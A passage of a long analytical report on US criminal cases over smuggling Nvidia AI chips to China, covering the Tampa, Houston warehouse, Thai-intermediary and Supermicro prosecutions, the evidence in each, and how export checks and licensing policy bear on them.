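Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) investigated the case. HSI and BIS routinely work with export declarations, so their involvement is consistent with an investigation that started from shipping records, but they would probably have joined however it began. The conspiracy allegedly continued until the arrests in November 2025, ten months after the last successful shipment. Agents may have spent part of that time watching the group try again, which would have given them better evidence of intent than the A100 shipments alone.

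### Where the case stands

Ho and Chen went into custody after their arrests, and a court released Raymond on bond. Li was in custody awaiting a detention hearing scheduled for the following week. A lawyer for Ho declined to comment.

| Defendant | Custody after arrest | Plea, verdict or sentence reported by May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hon Ning Ho | Held | None |
| Brian Raymond | Released on bond | None |
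| Cham Li | Held pending a hearing | None |
| Jing Chen | Held | None |

The last column is based on *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), which still described the case as a set of allegations in May 2026. A defendant could have made a deal that isn't public, since courts sometimes keep a plea sealed while a defendant cooperates. The case is *U.S. v. Ho*, number 25-cr-00530, in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida.

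President Trump's announcement on H200 sales to China came weeks after the arrests. FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports* called these the same chips as in the Tampa case. That is true of the 50 H200s, which never arrived, but the case also involved A100s, which the announcement did not cover. The announcement also doesn't give the defendants much of a legal argument, because sales still need a licence and prosecutors say that nobody in the group applied for one.

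### A realtor as a warning sign

Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, asked why a local realty company was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand, and called it "a round peg in a square hole". The BIS list of warning signs has long included orders for products that do not fit the buyer's line of business, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers.

A vendor could have checked Janford easily. Florida's company register is public, and a search for Janford's name would have shown who ran it. The vendor could then have looked for a website or a property listing. A visit to the office would have settled the matter. Unlike ALX's supposed customer in Singapore, Janford was in an American city, so any vendor with a representative in Tampa could have made that visit.

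A real estate company ordering data-centre chips is a warning sign, but it only helps if the person who sees it is honest. Raymond's company would have been the natural one to question the order, but prosecutors say Raymond was part of the conspiracy. That left the other vendors, the freight company, the banks and the government to notice it. A bank may have found the company's name reassuring, since foreigners often wire money to Florida to buy property, though a more careful bank might have considered that Florida has restricted purchases by buyers from China since July 2023. There is no public evidence that Ho and Li chose the name with banks in mind, and it may have been left over from an earlier plan.

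Documents show that Ho tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in May 2025. Prosecutors can present this as an attempt to fix the mismatch between its name and its chip purchases after somebody had noticed it. Ho could answer that a business that has moved into AI hardware should have a name that reflects it. Either way, such a mismatch is a weak warning sign, because a company can change its name for a small filing fee and the next smuggler can register as an AI company from the start. Checking for a mismatch would also have missed ALX and Earthmade, which were computer resellers.

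Checking for mismatches between a company's name and its purchases would also flag many honest buyers. Cryptocurrency miners have become AI cloud companies, and data centres are a kind of real estate. One of the world's largest operators is called Digital Realty. A mismatch is a reason to ask for an explanation. Janford would also have had to explain its phony office, its lack of any property business and its money from China, which look bad in combination.

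### Why a few hundred chips are hard to see

Over roughly the same months that Janford allegedly shipped its A100s, the network in the Houston warehouse case exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department. That is about 40 times the payments in the Tampa case. The alleged Supermicro scheme, at $2.5 billion, is more than 600 times those payments.

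Buyers in a scheme on that scale place orders that a manufacturer's senior staff will notice, and they need a plausible data centre, with enough power and floor space, in case anyone visits. Janford needed no such cover. Fifty loose H200s would fit in the back of a car, and ten eight-chip servers weigh a little over a tonne, an ordinary air freight consignment. Export control officers can make only a limited number of end-use checks, and are unlikely to use one on a few pallets in Malaysia.

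Even a small scheme creates paperwork. Every export needs a purchase, a payment, a declared recipient and a carrier, whether it contains 50 chips or 5,000. A smuggler who splits a large order among many small companies creates more records per chip and involves more people who might talk. But investigators must also do more work per chip, and breaking up one such company removes very little of the supply. The 400 A100s have about a sixth of the computing power at which BIS now requires a licence for a data centre that serves Chinese companies.

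Once agents knew about Janford, they could look out for its next order, so its later export attempts were much riskier than its earlier ones. The fact that two of its four exports were stopped therefore doesn't mean that half of all smuggling attempts are detected. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many similar companies went unnoticed, which a prosecution cannot reveal. Kehoe did not think Janford was the only such company.

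## The Houston warehouse case

On 8 December 2025, less than three weeks after the Tampa arrests, prosecutors in Houston announced what they called the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty on 10 October over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Prosecutors named the investigation Operation Gatekeeper and also charged Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who have pleaded not guilty. The warehouse in the case is in Secaucus, New Jersey.

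Hsu's plea establishes some of the facts. Most of the rest come from sworn statements by two BIS special agents. Fox (2025) set out the evidence against Yuan in *Criminal Complaint*, and O'Neill (2025) set out the evidence against Gong in a separate *Criminal Complaint*. Both complaints quote chat messages at length, translated from Mandarin, so readers can judge more of the evidence for themselves than in the ALX or Tampa cases.

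### What Hsu bought

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it dormant for ten years. In October 2024 the company began ordering chips. It agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, or about $22,900 a chip, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). The chips came on baseboards, which are circuit boards that hold eight GPUs and fit inside a server.

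The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) gives the fullest account of the plea agreement. The supplier was Lenovo, which has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Hsu's first order was 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the country without a licence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. This makes it hard for him to claim he did not know the rules. On 12 November Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect the boards, then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". The boards left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong.

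The second order was for 300 baseboards at $55.6 million, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. The real customer was a Hong Kong logistics company, which The Wire China identified from court papers as Fortune Global. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. The public evidence against ALX does not link a customer's payment to a purchase in this way.

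The first instalment, 32 baseboards, got as far as Atlanta, where BIS agents stopped it on 24 February.

Nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part, and the company told The Wire China that Hsu had falsified the customer's identity and paperwork. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have done better checks. Hao Global had done no business for a decade and gave a vacant office suite as its address, so a visit would have raised doubts, as with Janford.

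The $160 million headline figure is the value of the chips Hsu agreed to buy. Hao Global paid $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. They credit law enforcement with stopping roughly another $100 million worth, but most of that seems to be chips Hsu ordered but never paid for.

### How agents found the warehouse

After the Atlanta detention, Hsu switched to a network of warehouses around New York. A new consignment left Lenovo's distribution centre on 14 March and the next day reached the New York warehouse of an American logistics company that the affidavits do not name. On 10 May agents interviewed the company's representative and learned that 14 pallets of Nvidia goods were in its other warehouse, in Secaucus, with 26 more on the way. "Engineers" were due to inspect them two days later.

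The orders came from a logistics company in China and listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. During at least one inspection, the representative saw that the goods were marked "Nvidia" and took photographs, which agents later obtained. Every shipment then went by truck to the same New York shipping company.

Grunewald believes somebody reported the scheme out of public spirit. That may be true of the warehouse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because BIS had stopped Hsu's goods in Atlanta eleven weeks earlier. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reported that the Atlanta shipment carried incorrect and misclassified shipping information. Agents could have followed Hsu's next consignment to the logistics company and then asked for an interview. Agents arrested Hsu in May, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to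 smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), though the public accounts do not give the day. What first led them to Hsu remains unknown.

### The SANDKYAN labels

On 12 May an undercover agent spent about an hour in the Secaucus warehouse and watched two workers cover the Nvidia labels on GPU baseboards with preprinted stickers for "SANDKYAN", a brand that agents could not find online. One worker told the agent in Mandarin that the new labels were for "export purposes" and then declined to discuss the subject. By the next day the boxes also had new outer labels describing the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan.

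O'Neill alleges that Gong, who owned a small technology company in Brooklyn, hired and directed these workers. They organised the jobs in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Gong allegedly posted the Secaucus address there and said that 60 units needed labels. Another member asked for the measurements of a GPU so that the stickers would hide the barcode and the Nvidia trademark, and later asked for photographs of the finished work. One worker told agents about doing four or five such jobs for Gong, who paid in cash or by cheque.

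From 12 March the New York shipping company filed export declarations that matched the stickers, describing the goods as "adapter" items bound for an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. It left the classification field blank and stated that no licence was needed. The forms named a Colorado company as the exporter, but agents who went to its address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

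Prosecutors allege that the goods went on from Canada to Hong Kong. A March bill of lading names the Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient of 23 "Sandkyan" adapters. But agents found the document two months after the goods had left, so they based their belief that these were GPUs on the matching description.

Unlike the shipment that ALX allegedly mislabelled, these goods might have survived an inspection. A customs officer who opened a crate would have found boxes and boards labelled as adapters, and would have needed to recognise an H200 baseboard by sight or look up the brand. (In the Supermicro case, by contrast, the alleged swapping of stickers concerned serial numbers.)

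The disguise also made the scheme easier to expose, because it required warehouse space, parcels of printed labels and a chat group of 20 to 30 people, and gave the workers an obvious reason to wonder what they were doing. The worker who spoke to agents knew from Chinese video sites that chips like these could not go to China and suspected that the job "was not a good thing".

### A ransom for goods in government hands

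Agents removed everything from the warehouse on 13 May. The goods, which BIS valued at about $30.3 million, included 91 H200 baseboards with room for 728 chips, as well as A100 baseboards, servers and boxes of loose H200s.

The people waiting for the goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them. Callers repeatedly phoned the warehouse where the government was keeping the goods, and a lawyer wrote to claim them for a second Colorado company. On 20 May the agent began exchanging messages with a Mandarin speaker who offered $1 million for their return. The government set up a bank account in Houston to receive the money. The buyer's side wanted a fictitious invoice to justify the payment and insisted on inspecting the goods before paying.

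An honest owner who lost $30 million worth of equipment would normally call the police. These owners instead offered a supposed thief $1 million, which suggests that they did not want the police to look at the equipment.

The Wire China identified Yuan's employer as Asiacom Americas, the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company. Fox alleges that Yuan joined the conspiracy on 21 May, when a senior colleague in Beijing added Yuan to a chat about recovering the goods, and that Yuan supplied the names of six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for the Virginia company. A member of the chat asked Yuan to make sure the inspectors did not mention China or where the goods were going, and Yuan agreed.

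The inspectors came on 27 May with lists and photographs that identified the SANDKYAN boards as Nvidia H200s. Undercover agents watched them open each box. The $1 million came through that day, and the agent told the buyers it was too late to load. When three trucks arrived the next morning, BIS openly detained the goods. One chat member then told the others to dissolve the group and delete everyone in it.

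The discussion then turned to what to tell BIS. One of Yuan's superiors shared a planning document, which Fox quotes, on how to present the Virginia company as the customer. The document described the second Colorado company as a shell that would not survive close scrutiny, and suggested building it a simple website. It also stated that the group had no way to explain how it had obtained some of the H200 cards.

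Yuan's messages are more ambiguous. On 28 May Yuan asked how the Hong Kong company was connected to the goods and wanted a reply "based on the facts". On 7 June Yuan warned that the dates did not fit and that manipulating the documents would look obvious. Fox reads this as worry that the cover story would fail, and the planning document makes that reading plausible. A defence lawyer could present the same messages as an executive objecting to a plan by superiors in Beijing.

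A separate shipment may be harder for Yuan to explain. In May, a colleague in Beijing asked for storage space, and 85 A100s worth about $663,000 arrived at the company's office in Virginia. An employee who was already helping the government photographed the boxes. One of the alleged conspirators told this employee to replace the Nvidia labels with false ones. According to the employee, Yuan accepted removing the labels but thought fake ones would look suspicious. The employee removed the original labels and gave them to agents.

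Agents tracked these chips to a warehouse in New Jersey, where they were listed as "contactor controllers" for a company in Germany. After agents visited on 3 June, the paperwork changed, and within three days the chips were due to fly to Taiwan instead. BIS detained them before they left. A sudden change of customer after a government visit is strong evidence against whoever arranged it, but Fox's account does not show that Yuan did.

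Yuan could also argue that nobody can join a conspiracy to export goods the government already holds. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), holding that a conspiracy does not end merely because the authorities have secretly made its goal impossible. In that case, police had seized a truckload of drugs before two of the defendants came to collect it. Prosecutors still have to prove that Yuan knew of an unlawful export and agreed to help.

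### The plea, the pending charges and the money

Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling and to the offence involving false export information. Those admissions prove nothing against Yuan or Gong, and public accounts of the plea do not establish that Hsu knew about the SANDKYAN stickers.

The goods in Secaucus may not have been Hsu's. The only bills of lading that agents found there named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller, and a single invoice named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s. The Hong Kong customer and the logistics company that handled both sets of goods connect the admitted purchases to the warehouse. Fox and O'Neill date the wider conspiracy from November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first order, so Hsu was probably one of several people buying for the same network.

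The messages are good evidence that Gong ran the relabelling. The evidence of what Gong knew about the export is weaker, because the worker who spoke to agents said that Gong never explained the purpose of the labels. Gong also belonged to a second chat, whose title combined the Hong Kong company's name with the words "New York Equipment Label Changing Service", which shows that Gong knew who the client was. A jury would still have to infer that Gong knew the export was illegal.

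Investigators traced more than $50 million in transfers from China to Hao Global, much of it through Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* also announced seizures worth over $50 million. Its subtitle says the seizures were of GPUs, while its text says they were of "Nvidia technologies and cash". The text is probably right. The New Jersey goods, the Atlanta baseboards (about $6 million at Hsu's purchase price), the 85 A100s and the ransom total about $38 million, and the government has not publicly itemised the rest.

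Hsu faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for the false export information. As a naturalised citizen, Hsu could also lose US citizenship. The court allowed Hsu to stay free on bond and set sentencing for 18 February 2026. The Wire China's account from 1 March mentions no sentence, and it is unclear whether the hearing went ahead. Hsu has agreed to cooperate, and courts often postpone sentencing while a defendant does so. As of 1 March, Yuan, who faces up to 20 years, and Gong, who faces up to ten, were awaiting a jury trial in Houston.

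### Prosecuting sales of a chip that Trump had just approved

Prosecutors announced the case on the same day that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, told reporters that the country that controlled these chips would dominate AI and lead the future. Selling them to China looks reckless if Ganjei was right, and it is hard to see what great harm Hsu had done if the sales were safe. Eight Democratic senators took the first view and attacked the sales rather than the prosecution.

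As worded, the announcement covered less than half of Hsu's orders, because 55 per cent of the chips were H100s. But the January 2026 rule extends the easier review to the H100, which has the same processing performance as the H200 but less memory, and to the older A100. Within six weeks of the announcement, all three types of chip in the case had become eligible for a licence in principle.

The prosecutors' language made the contradiction look worse. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, describes exports of these chips to China as "strictly prohibited". The office kept that wording when it updated the page on 28 January, two weeks after the new rule took effect. The phrase was imprecise even in 2024, because the law required a licence for these exports rather than banning them.

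Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a former National Security Council staffer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department has to enforce the law as it stood at the time, whatever the White House decides later. Rostoum added that smuggled chips end up with unknown users, which undermines any attempt to control sales.

The legal half of this reply is very strong. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for violating a wartime price regulation to proceed even though the government had since revoked the regulation. The licence requirement for chips is still in force. Hsu's trade would not have qualified for the easier review, because the first shipment went through Singapore and Hsu hid the customer, whose identity officials must know for a licensing system to work.

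The argument about harm holds up less well. Officials can screen a licensed buyer and attach conditions, so a licensed H200 is less worrying than one they can't trace. That justifies punishing the deception, but it doesn't support Ganjei's claim that possession of the chips will decide who leads the world. It's also a little glib to tell someone in Hsu's position that they should have applied for a licence when the policy then was to refuse.

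The objection could therefore matter more at sentencing than in deciding guilt. Hsu pleaded guilty two months before Trump's announcement, but the federal sentencing guidelines for export offences allow a judge to consider how much a violation threatened national security. Defence lawyers could argue that the threat was small if the US government was willing to license the same chips soon afterwards. Prosecutors could answer that Hsu sent the chips to buyers nobody had screened.

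At a trial of Yuan or Gong, the issue would be what each knew and intended in the spring of 2025, and a judge might well exclude evidence about a policy announced that December. Their lawyers did not respond to The Wire China's requests for comment, and it is unclear how much they intend to rely on the policy.

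## An attempted purchase through Thailand that suppliers reported

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Atlanta charged Stanley Yi Zheng, 56, of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly, 49, of Hopewell Junction, New York, and Tommy Shad English, 53, of Atlanta with conspiracy to commit smuggling and export control violations. The three allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company and send them to China. The suppliers doubted the buyer, and the sale fell through. Because the charge is conspiracy, prosecutors have to prove what the three intended to do with the servers.

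### The order

Prosecutors say the conspiracy began in May 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Kelly set up a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership" that month, Gerut reported.

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* gives the fullest account of the complaint. Only English, who ran a Georgia company that distributed IT equipment, had an obvious reason to order servers. Kelly's company in New York advised foreign start-ups on entering the American market, and Zheng's, in Hong Kong, supposedly sold fitness electronics.

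In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers, claiming to act for a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China or any other country under the stricter rules. In January 2024 English sent the supplier more than $20 million as part payment.

The complaint does not name the supplier, but CRN reported that it was probably Supermicro, based on a model number on a redacted purchase order. That model holds eight chips, so the 600 restricted servers would have contained 4,800 chips, about two-thirds as many as Hsu agreed to buy.

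The purchase order is dated 29 December 2023 and covers only 232 servers, for $61,788,560. It was probably one instalment of the larger deal. The price per server was $266,330, and 600 servers at that price would have cost about $160 million. That leaves $10 million for the other 150, or about $68,000 each, which is plausible for machines without restricted chips.

Prosecutors have not disclosed who supplied the $20 million. A transfer from a Chinese company, like the payments in the ALX and Tampa cases, would be good evidence of a real customer in China. With no such transfer disclosed, the public evidence of a Chinese buyer comes from the defendants' own messages.

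### The suppliers' questions

English's signature was enough to keep the order open for about three months. Supermicro took the part payment the same month it was preparing a compliance review. English then asked the company to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread about the review.

Supermicro replied on 26 January, noting that Zheng's company was in China and calling it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. It also told the three that American companies could not sell to businesses headquartered in China. This slightly overstated the restrictions, but officials would almost certainly have refused a licence.

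The public accounts don't include a reply from any of the three. The email is still useful to prosecutors because anyone who read it would struggle to claim they didn't know about the restriction from that day on. It doesn't show what English knew when signing the certificate three months earlier.

Because server makers depend on Nvidia for chips, Nvidia can ask about the final customer even when it isn't selling to that customer directly. In early February, its staff tried to verify the Thai end user and could not. They told Supermicro of their suspicions, and Supermicro put the order on hold and refunded the money. Supermicro had spotted the warning signs first, but according to CRN, it stopped the sale because of Nvidia's doubts.

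Because of the refund, the buyers lost very little on the attempt. In April, English came back with a certificate naming a second Thai company as the end user. The Justice Department says this order was for 500 servers, while CRN says it was for 500 H100 chips, which would fit in 63 servers. That deal also failed, and nobody has publicly explained why.

Somewhat surprisingly, English got as far as a second certificate two months after Nvidia failed to find the first customer. BIS had heard about the scheme by then, so agents may have asked Supermicro to keep talking, but no public account mentions such a request.

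### Who told the government

Accounts of the tip-off differ. Citing the 41-page complaint, Lucas (2026) reported in *‘Do Not Mention China’* that Nvidia and Supermicro alerted federal law enforcement, but gave no date. According to CRN, the investigation began with an anonymous email to BIS in early 2024 accusing English's company of trying to move Supermicro's products to China. The sender attached screenshots of emails between English, Zheng and others about the deal. Tom's Hardware's *Three individuals charged with attempting to break US sanctions on AI chips* (2026) said only that the server maker had probably reported the men.

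Both versions could be true. The screenshots came from someone with access to the emails, and Supermicro's staff had at least some of those emails. An employee might have written to BIS without waiting for the company, which could have made its own report later. Someone at the Thai company, or a potential partner the three had approached, might also have had copies. A compliance department would normally sign its report, so the anonymity makes it slightly less likely that either company formally sent the screenshots.

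Who reported English matters for judging how well supplier checks detect smuggling. The companies' procedures blocked the sale in either case. If the companies made the report, the government also learned of the attempt through those procedures, but if an individual did, it found out because that person decided to write an email.

American export rules forbid a supplier from making a sale it knows will break them, but generally don't require it to report a customer it has turned away. A company may prefer to stay quiet, since reporting one customer can lead to questions about its others. To encourage reporting, BIS announced in April 2023 that a company that reported someone else's violation could earn credit if it later faced a penalty itself.

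Such reports are valuable because suppliers see things that officials don't. English's order had no export declaration because nothing had shipped, but Supermicro had the certificates, the payment and an email thread that included people who shouldn't have been on it. It could also act before the servers left, whereas an export control officer usually visits after delivery. A supplier can refuse to sell, but it has to rely on what the buyer chooses to provide, because it can't search an office or force anyone to hand over bank statements.

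### The stop at Newark

On 13 February 2026 Kelly landed at Newark airport on a flight from Rome. Officers from Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations stopped Kelly and kept a laptop and a phone for a border search. They found the "GPU Partnership" messages on the phone.

Police inside the United States generally need a warrant to search a phone, but officers at the border, including at international airports, generally do not. Some courts require grounds for suspicion before a forensic search of a phone at the border. The federal appeals court that covers Georgia held in *United States v. Touset* (2018) that officers need no suspicion, so Kelly's lawyers would have a hard time keeping the messages out of a trial in Atlanta.

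Investigators had few other ways to read the chat. WhatsApp cannot read encrypted messages in transit, and a warrant served on the company would normally yield account details rather than conversations. Agents could have sought a warrant to seize Kelly's phone at home, but they would have needed probable cause. The public accounts don't establish whether agents were waiting for Kelly to travel, though the presence of Homeland Security Investigations, one of the agencies on the case, makes a chance stop less likely.

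In the earliest quoted messages, from June 2023, Kelly told English that "they", presumably the supplier, wanted more information about English's company, its customers and its revenue. English replied that he had faked this information weeks earlier. If prosecutors have the context right, English was admitting to forgery, but its purpose seems to have been to make his company look respectable. He didn't mention a false destination in the reply.

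In July Zheng posted the prices of Nvidia chips in China. Prosecutors argue that the message shows all three knew where the servers were going. According to Tom's Hardware, the list covered the A100, A800, H100 and H800. Selling the A800 and H800 in China was still lawful that July, so those prices could reflect legal business, but the A100 and H100 prices are harder to explain that way.

English also wrote in the group that the chips were "like gold", that the supplier was strict about who got them, and that he wanted it in writing that nothing illegal was going on. A defence lawyer would presumably start with that request, since someone who asks for such an assurance may want to obey the law. Prosecutors could reply that English knew enough to be worried and signed the second certificate after Supermicro had explained the problem.

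The evidence against Kelly and Zheng is stronger. In March 2024, weeks after the first order collapsed, Kelly drafted a message to recruit new partners. In it, Kelly mentioned customers in China, called China "a banned country for distribution" and invited people to act as a "pass through partner". Zheng answered within half an hour that they had to remove every reference to China because it would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. Kelly pointed out that they had already told much the same to other people, who are now potential witnesses.

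Zheng replied that they were only talking and that nobody could use it as evidence against them. Such talk is often the best evidence in a conspiracy case. English does not appear in the published part of this exchange, so the case against English depends more on the certificates, the January email and the group chat.

### Twenty-five months from refusal to charges

The complaints are dated 20 March 2026, a little over 25 months after the first purchase collapsed in early February 2024 and about 23 months after the second attempt in April 2024. BIS had the anonymous tip for nearly all of that time.

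Agents needed only five weeks to obtain the complaints once they had Kelly's phone, so most of the delay came in the two years before Newark. They may have judged that the emails and certificates could not prove wilfulness without the private messages. They may also have put the case behind others in which chips were actually being shipped, which would have been sensible. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most export investigations take years, and that cases now under investigation may not lead to charges for several more years.

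More staff could help, though they would not have made Kelly's messages easier to read. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal 2027, which would double its export control workforce.

The delay did not harm the prosecution, since the usual time limit for federal charges is five years. But a prosecution on this timetable is far too slow to keep chips out of China. If the suppliers had filled the October order, a Chinese customer could have run 4,800 chips for about two years before the first arrest. By then Nvidia had replaced the H100 with the B200 and B300. The attempt also stayed secret until 2026, so it could not deter other smugglers before then.

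Agents can move much faster when they know where the goods are. In the Houston case, they emptied the Secaucus warehouse three days after interviewing the logistics company. The Thai case was less urgent because there was nothing to seize and the suppliers had already reported the attempted purchase.

Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. In mid-May Zheng was in custody without bail, and prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges, according to Gerut. All three were then charged by complaint, although CRN and Tom's Hardware described them as indicted. Prosecutors normally have 30 days after an arrest to obtain an indictment, so the June date implies an extension. Defendants sometimes agree to one during plea talks, but there is no public evidence of such talks here. It is unclear whether a grand jury has since indicted any of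 the three, or whether Kelly and English are on bail. No plea or verdict is publicly known. Zheng told the court in California that he would hire his own lawyer, and English's lawyer declined to comment.

### Nvidia's claim that its checks work

Nvidia told CRN that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well" and that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us". If the allegations are true, the second statement is right, and Nvidia deserves credit for it. Its staff looked for the Thai customer instead of relying on a signed form, and Supermicro gave up a $170 million sale.

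One refused order is far too little evidence for the first statement. English made the suppliers' job easy by copying a Chinese company into an email about export compliance. A more careful buyer would have copied in a Thai director instead, provided a working telephone number and rented a data centre to show visitors. Nvidia's check might have caught that buyer too, but this case doesn't show whether it would have.

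Supermicro turned English away twice, but over the same months it allegedly supplied ALX with H100s for customers whom US officers could not confirm. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reported that American officials suspect another Thai company of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of Supermicro servers to China. In the prosecution over that alleged scheme, dummy servers allegedly got past Supermicro's own inspectors. Asia Times (2026) noted that prosecutors have not said whether the two cases are connected.

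*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) says US officials have reportedly also pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. Nvidia could fairly answer that no check will stop every buyer who lies. In that case, the useful measure of its checks is how many of the orders it approved ended up in China, which can't be determined from a complaint about an order it refused.

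## The Supermicro case: dummy servers and deceived inspectors

On 19 March 2026, the day before the complaints in the Thai case, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against a co-founder of Supermicro, the company that had apparently turned English away. They accuse him of helping another buyer, a company in Southeast Asia, get past Supermicro's export checks. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025, more than eight times the sum in the Earthmade indictment. Prosecutors allege that it sent large numbers of the servers to China and set out dummies for inspectors.

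The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names three defendants. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, of Fremont, California, sat on Supermicro's board and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside broker from Taiwan whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California on the day the indictment became public, but Chang was a fugitive. Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges, and the case has not gone to trial.

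The indictment does not name Supermicro, but the company identified itself that day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1" and say only that it is in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg's report about a suspected Thai intermediary appears to concern the same buyer.

### From the factory to unmarked boxes

Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at Company-1 to order servers, and Company-1 placed the orders in its own name. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

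The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s, according to Nonproarchive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The B200 is too powerful for the easier licence review that BIS introduced in January 2026, so defence lawyers would have a weaker basis than those in the Houston case for arguing that the government now tolerates such sales.

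Shipping the servers through Taiwan probably had an ordinary business purpose, since Supermicro has factories there, but it may also have made the trade harder to spot. If Supermicro was shipping servers to its own Taiwanese operation, an analyst reading American export declarations would have seen a well-known manufacturer moving its own stock. The delivery from Taiwan to Company-1 would not have appeared in those declarations.

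The unmarked boxes were a simpler disguise than the SANDKYAN stickers in the Houston case. Repacking the real servers in them would also have left the group with empty Supermicro boxes, which it may have reused for the dummy servers. Prosecutors say the dummies were later in Supermicro packaging, but the public accounts do not establish that it came from the real servers.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives produced false records and messages presenting Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve Company-1's share of the available servers. Unlike in the earlier cases, where a buyer lied to the manufacturer, two of the people who allegedly prepared the false material worked for Supermicro and could find out what its compliance staff wanted to see.

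Prosecutors charged all three defendants with three conspiracies: to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The smuggling count carries up to five years in prison instead of the usual ten because prosecutors charged an agreement to smuggle under the general conspiracy law. The fraud count fits the alleged deception of government inspectors particularly well.

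Payments for the servers passed through banks in Manhattan, which helps explain why prosecutors in New York brought a case about a company in San Jose. The March indictment nonetheless contained no money laundering charge.

### Two very different sums

Company-1 paid $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged that all of those servers went to China. Their firmest figure for diversion is at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers between late April and mid-May 2025.

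Some press accounts confuse the two. ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026), a Russian report based on Datacenter Dynamics, said that servers worth about $2.5 billion had gone to China. The Justice Department has not published a total for the whole period, but the $2.5 billion figure may be roughly right, because the department says the scheme sent "massive quantities" there and the $510 million covers only about three weeks.

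The smaller figure also leaves out servers that Supermicro assembled outside the United States, though sending those to China could still break American law. Prosecutors may have counted the American-assembled servers separately because a charge of smuggling from the United States is easier to prove for a machine that left an American factory.

The $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, with some 14,500 chips, at the price of about $281,000 per server that Earthmade allegedly paid. Servers with B200s cost more, so the real numbers were probably lower. Two large cargo aircraft could carry 1,800 servers, which would weigh about 190 tonnes. The alleged shipments averaged $170 million a week, as much as English's entire order.

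Company-1 became one of Supermicro's largest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in the fourth quarter of the financial year, according to ServerNews's report on the indictment. Supermicro's financial year ends in June, so this was probably April to June 2024. A year later, the servers allegedly going to China each week were worth about twenty times what Company-1 had spent in an average week of that quarter.

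Fortune (2026) quoted a message about Nvidia GPUs from an exchange between Liaw and another executive: "Let us run fast before May 13!" The reason to hurry was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required Company-1 to convince the government as well as Supermicro from mid-May 2025. BIS ultimately did not enforce the rule.

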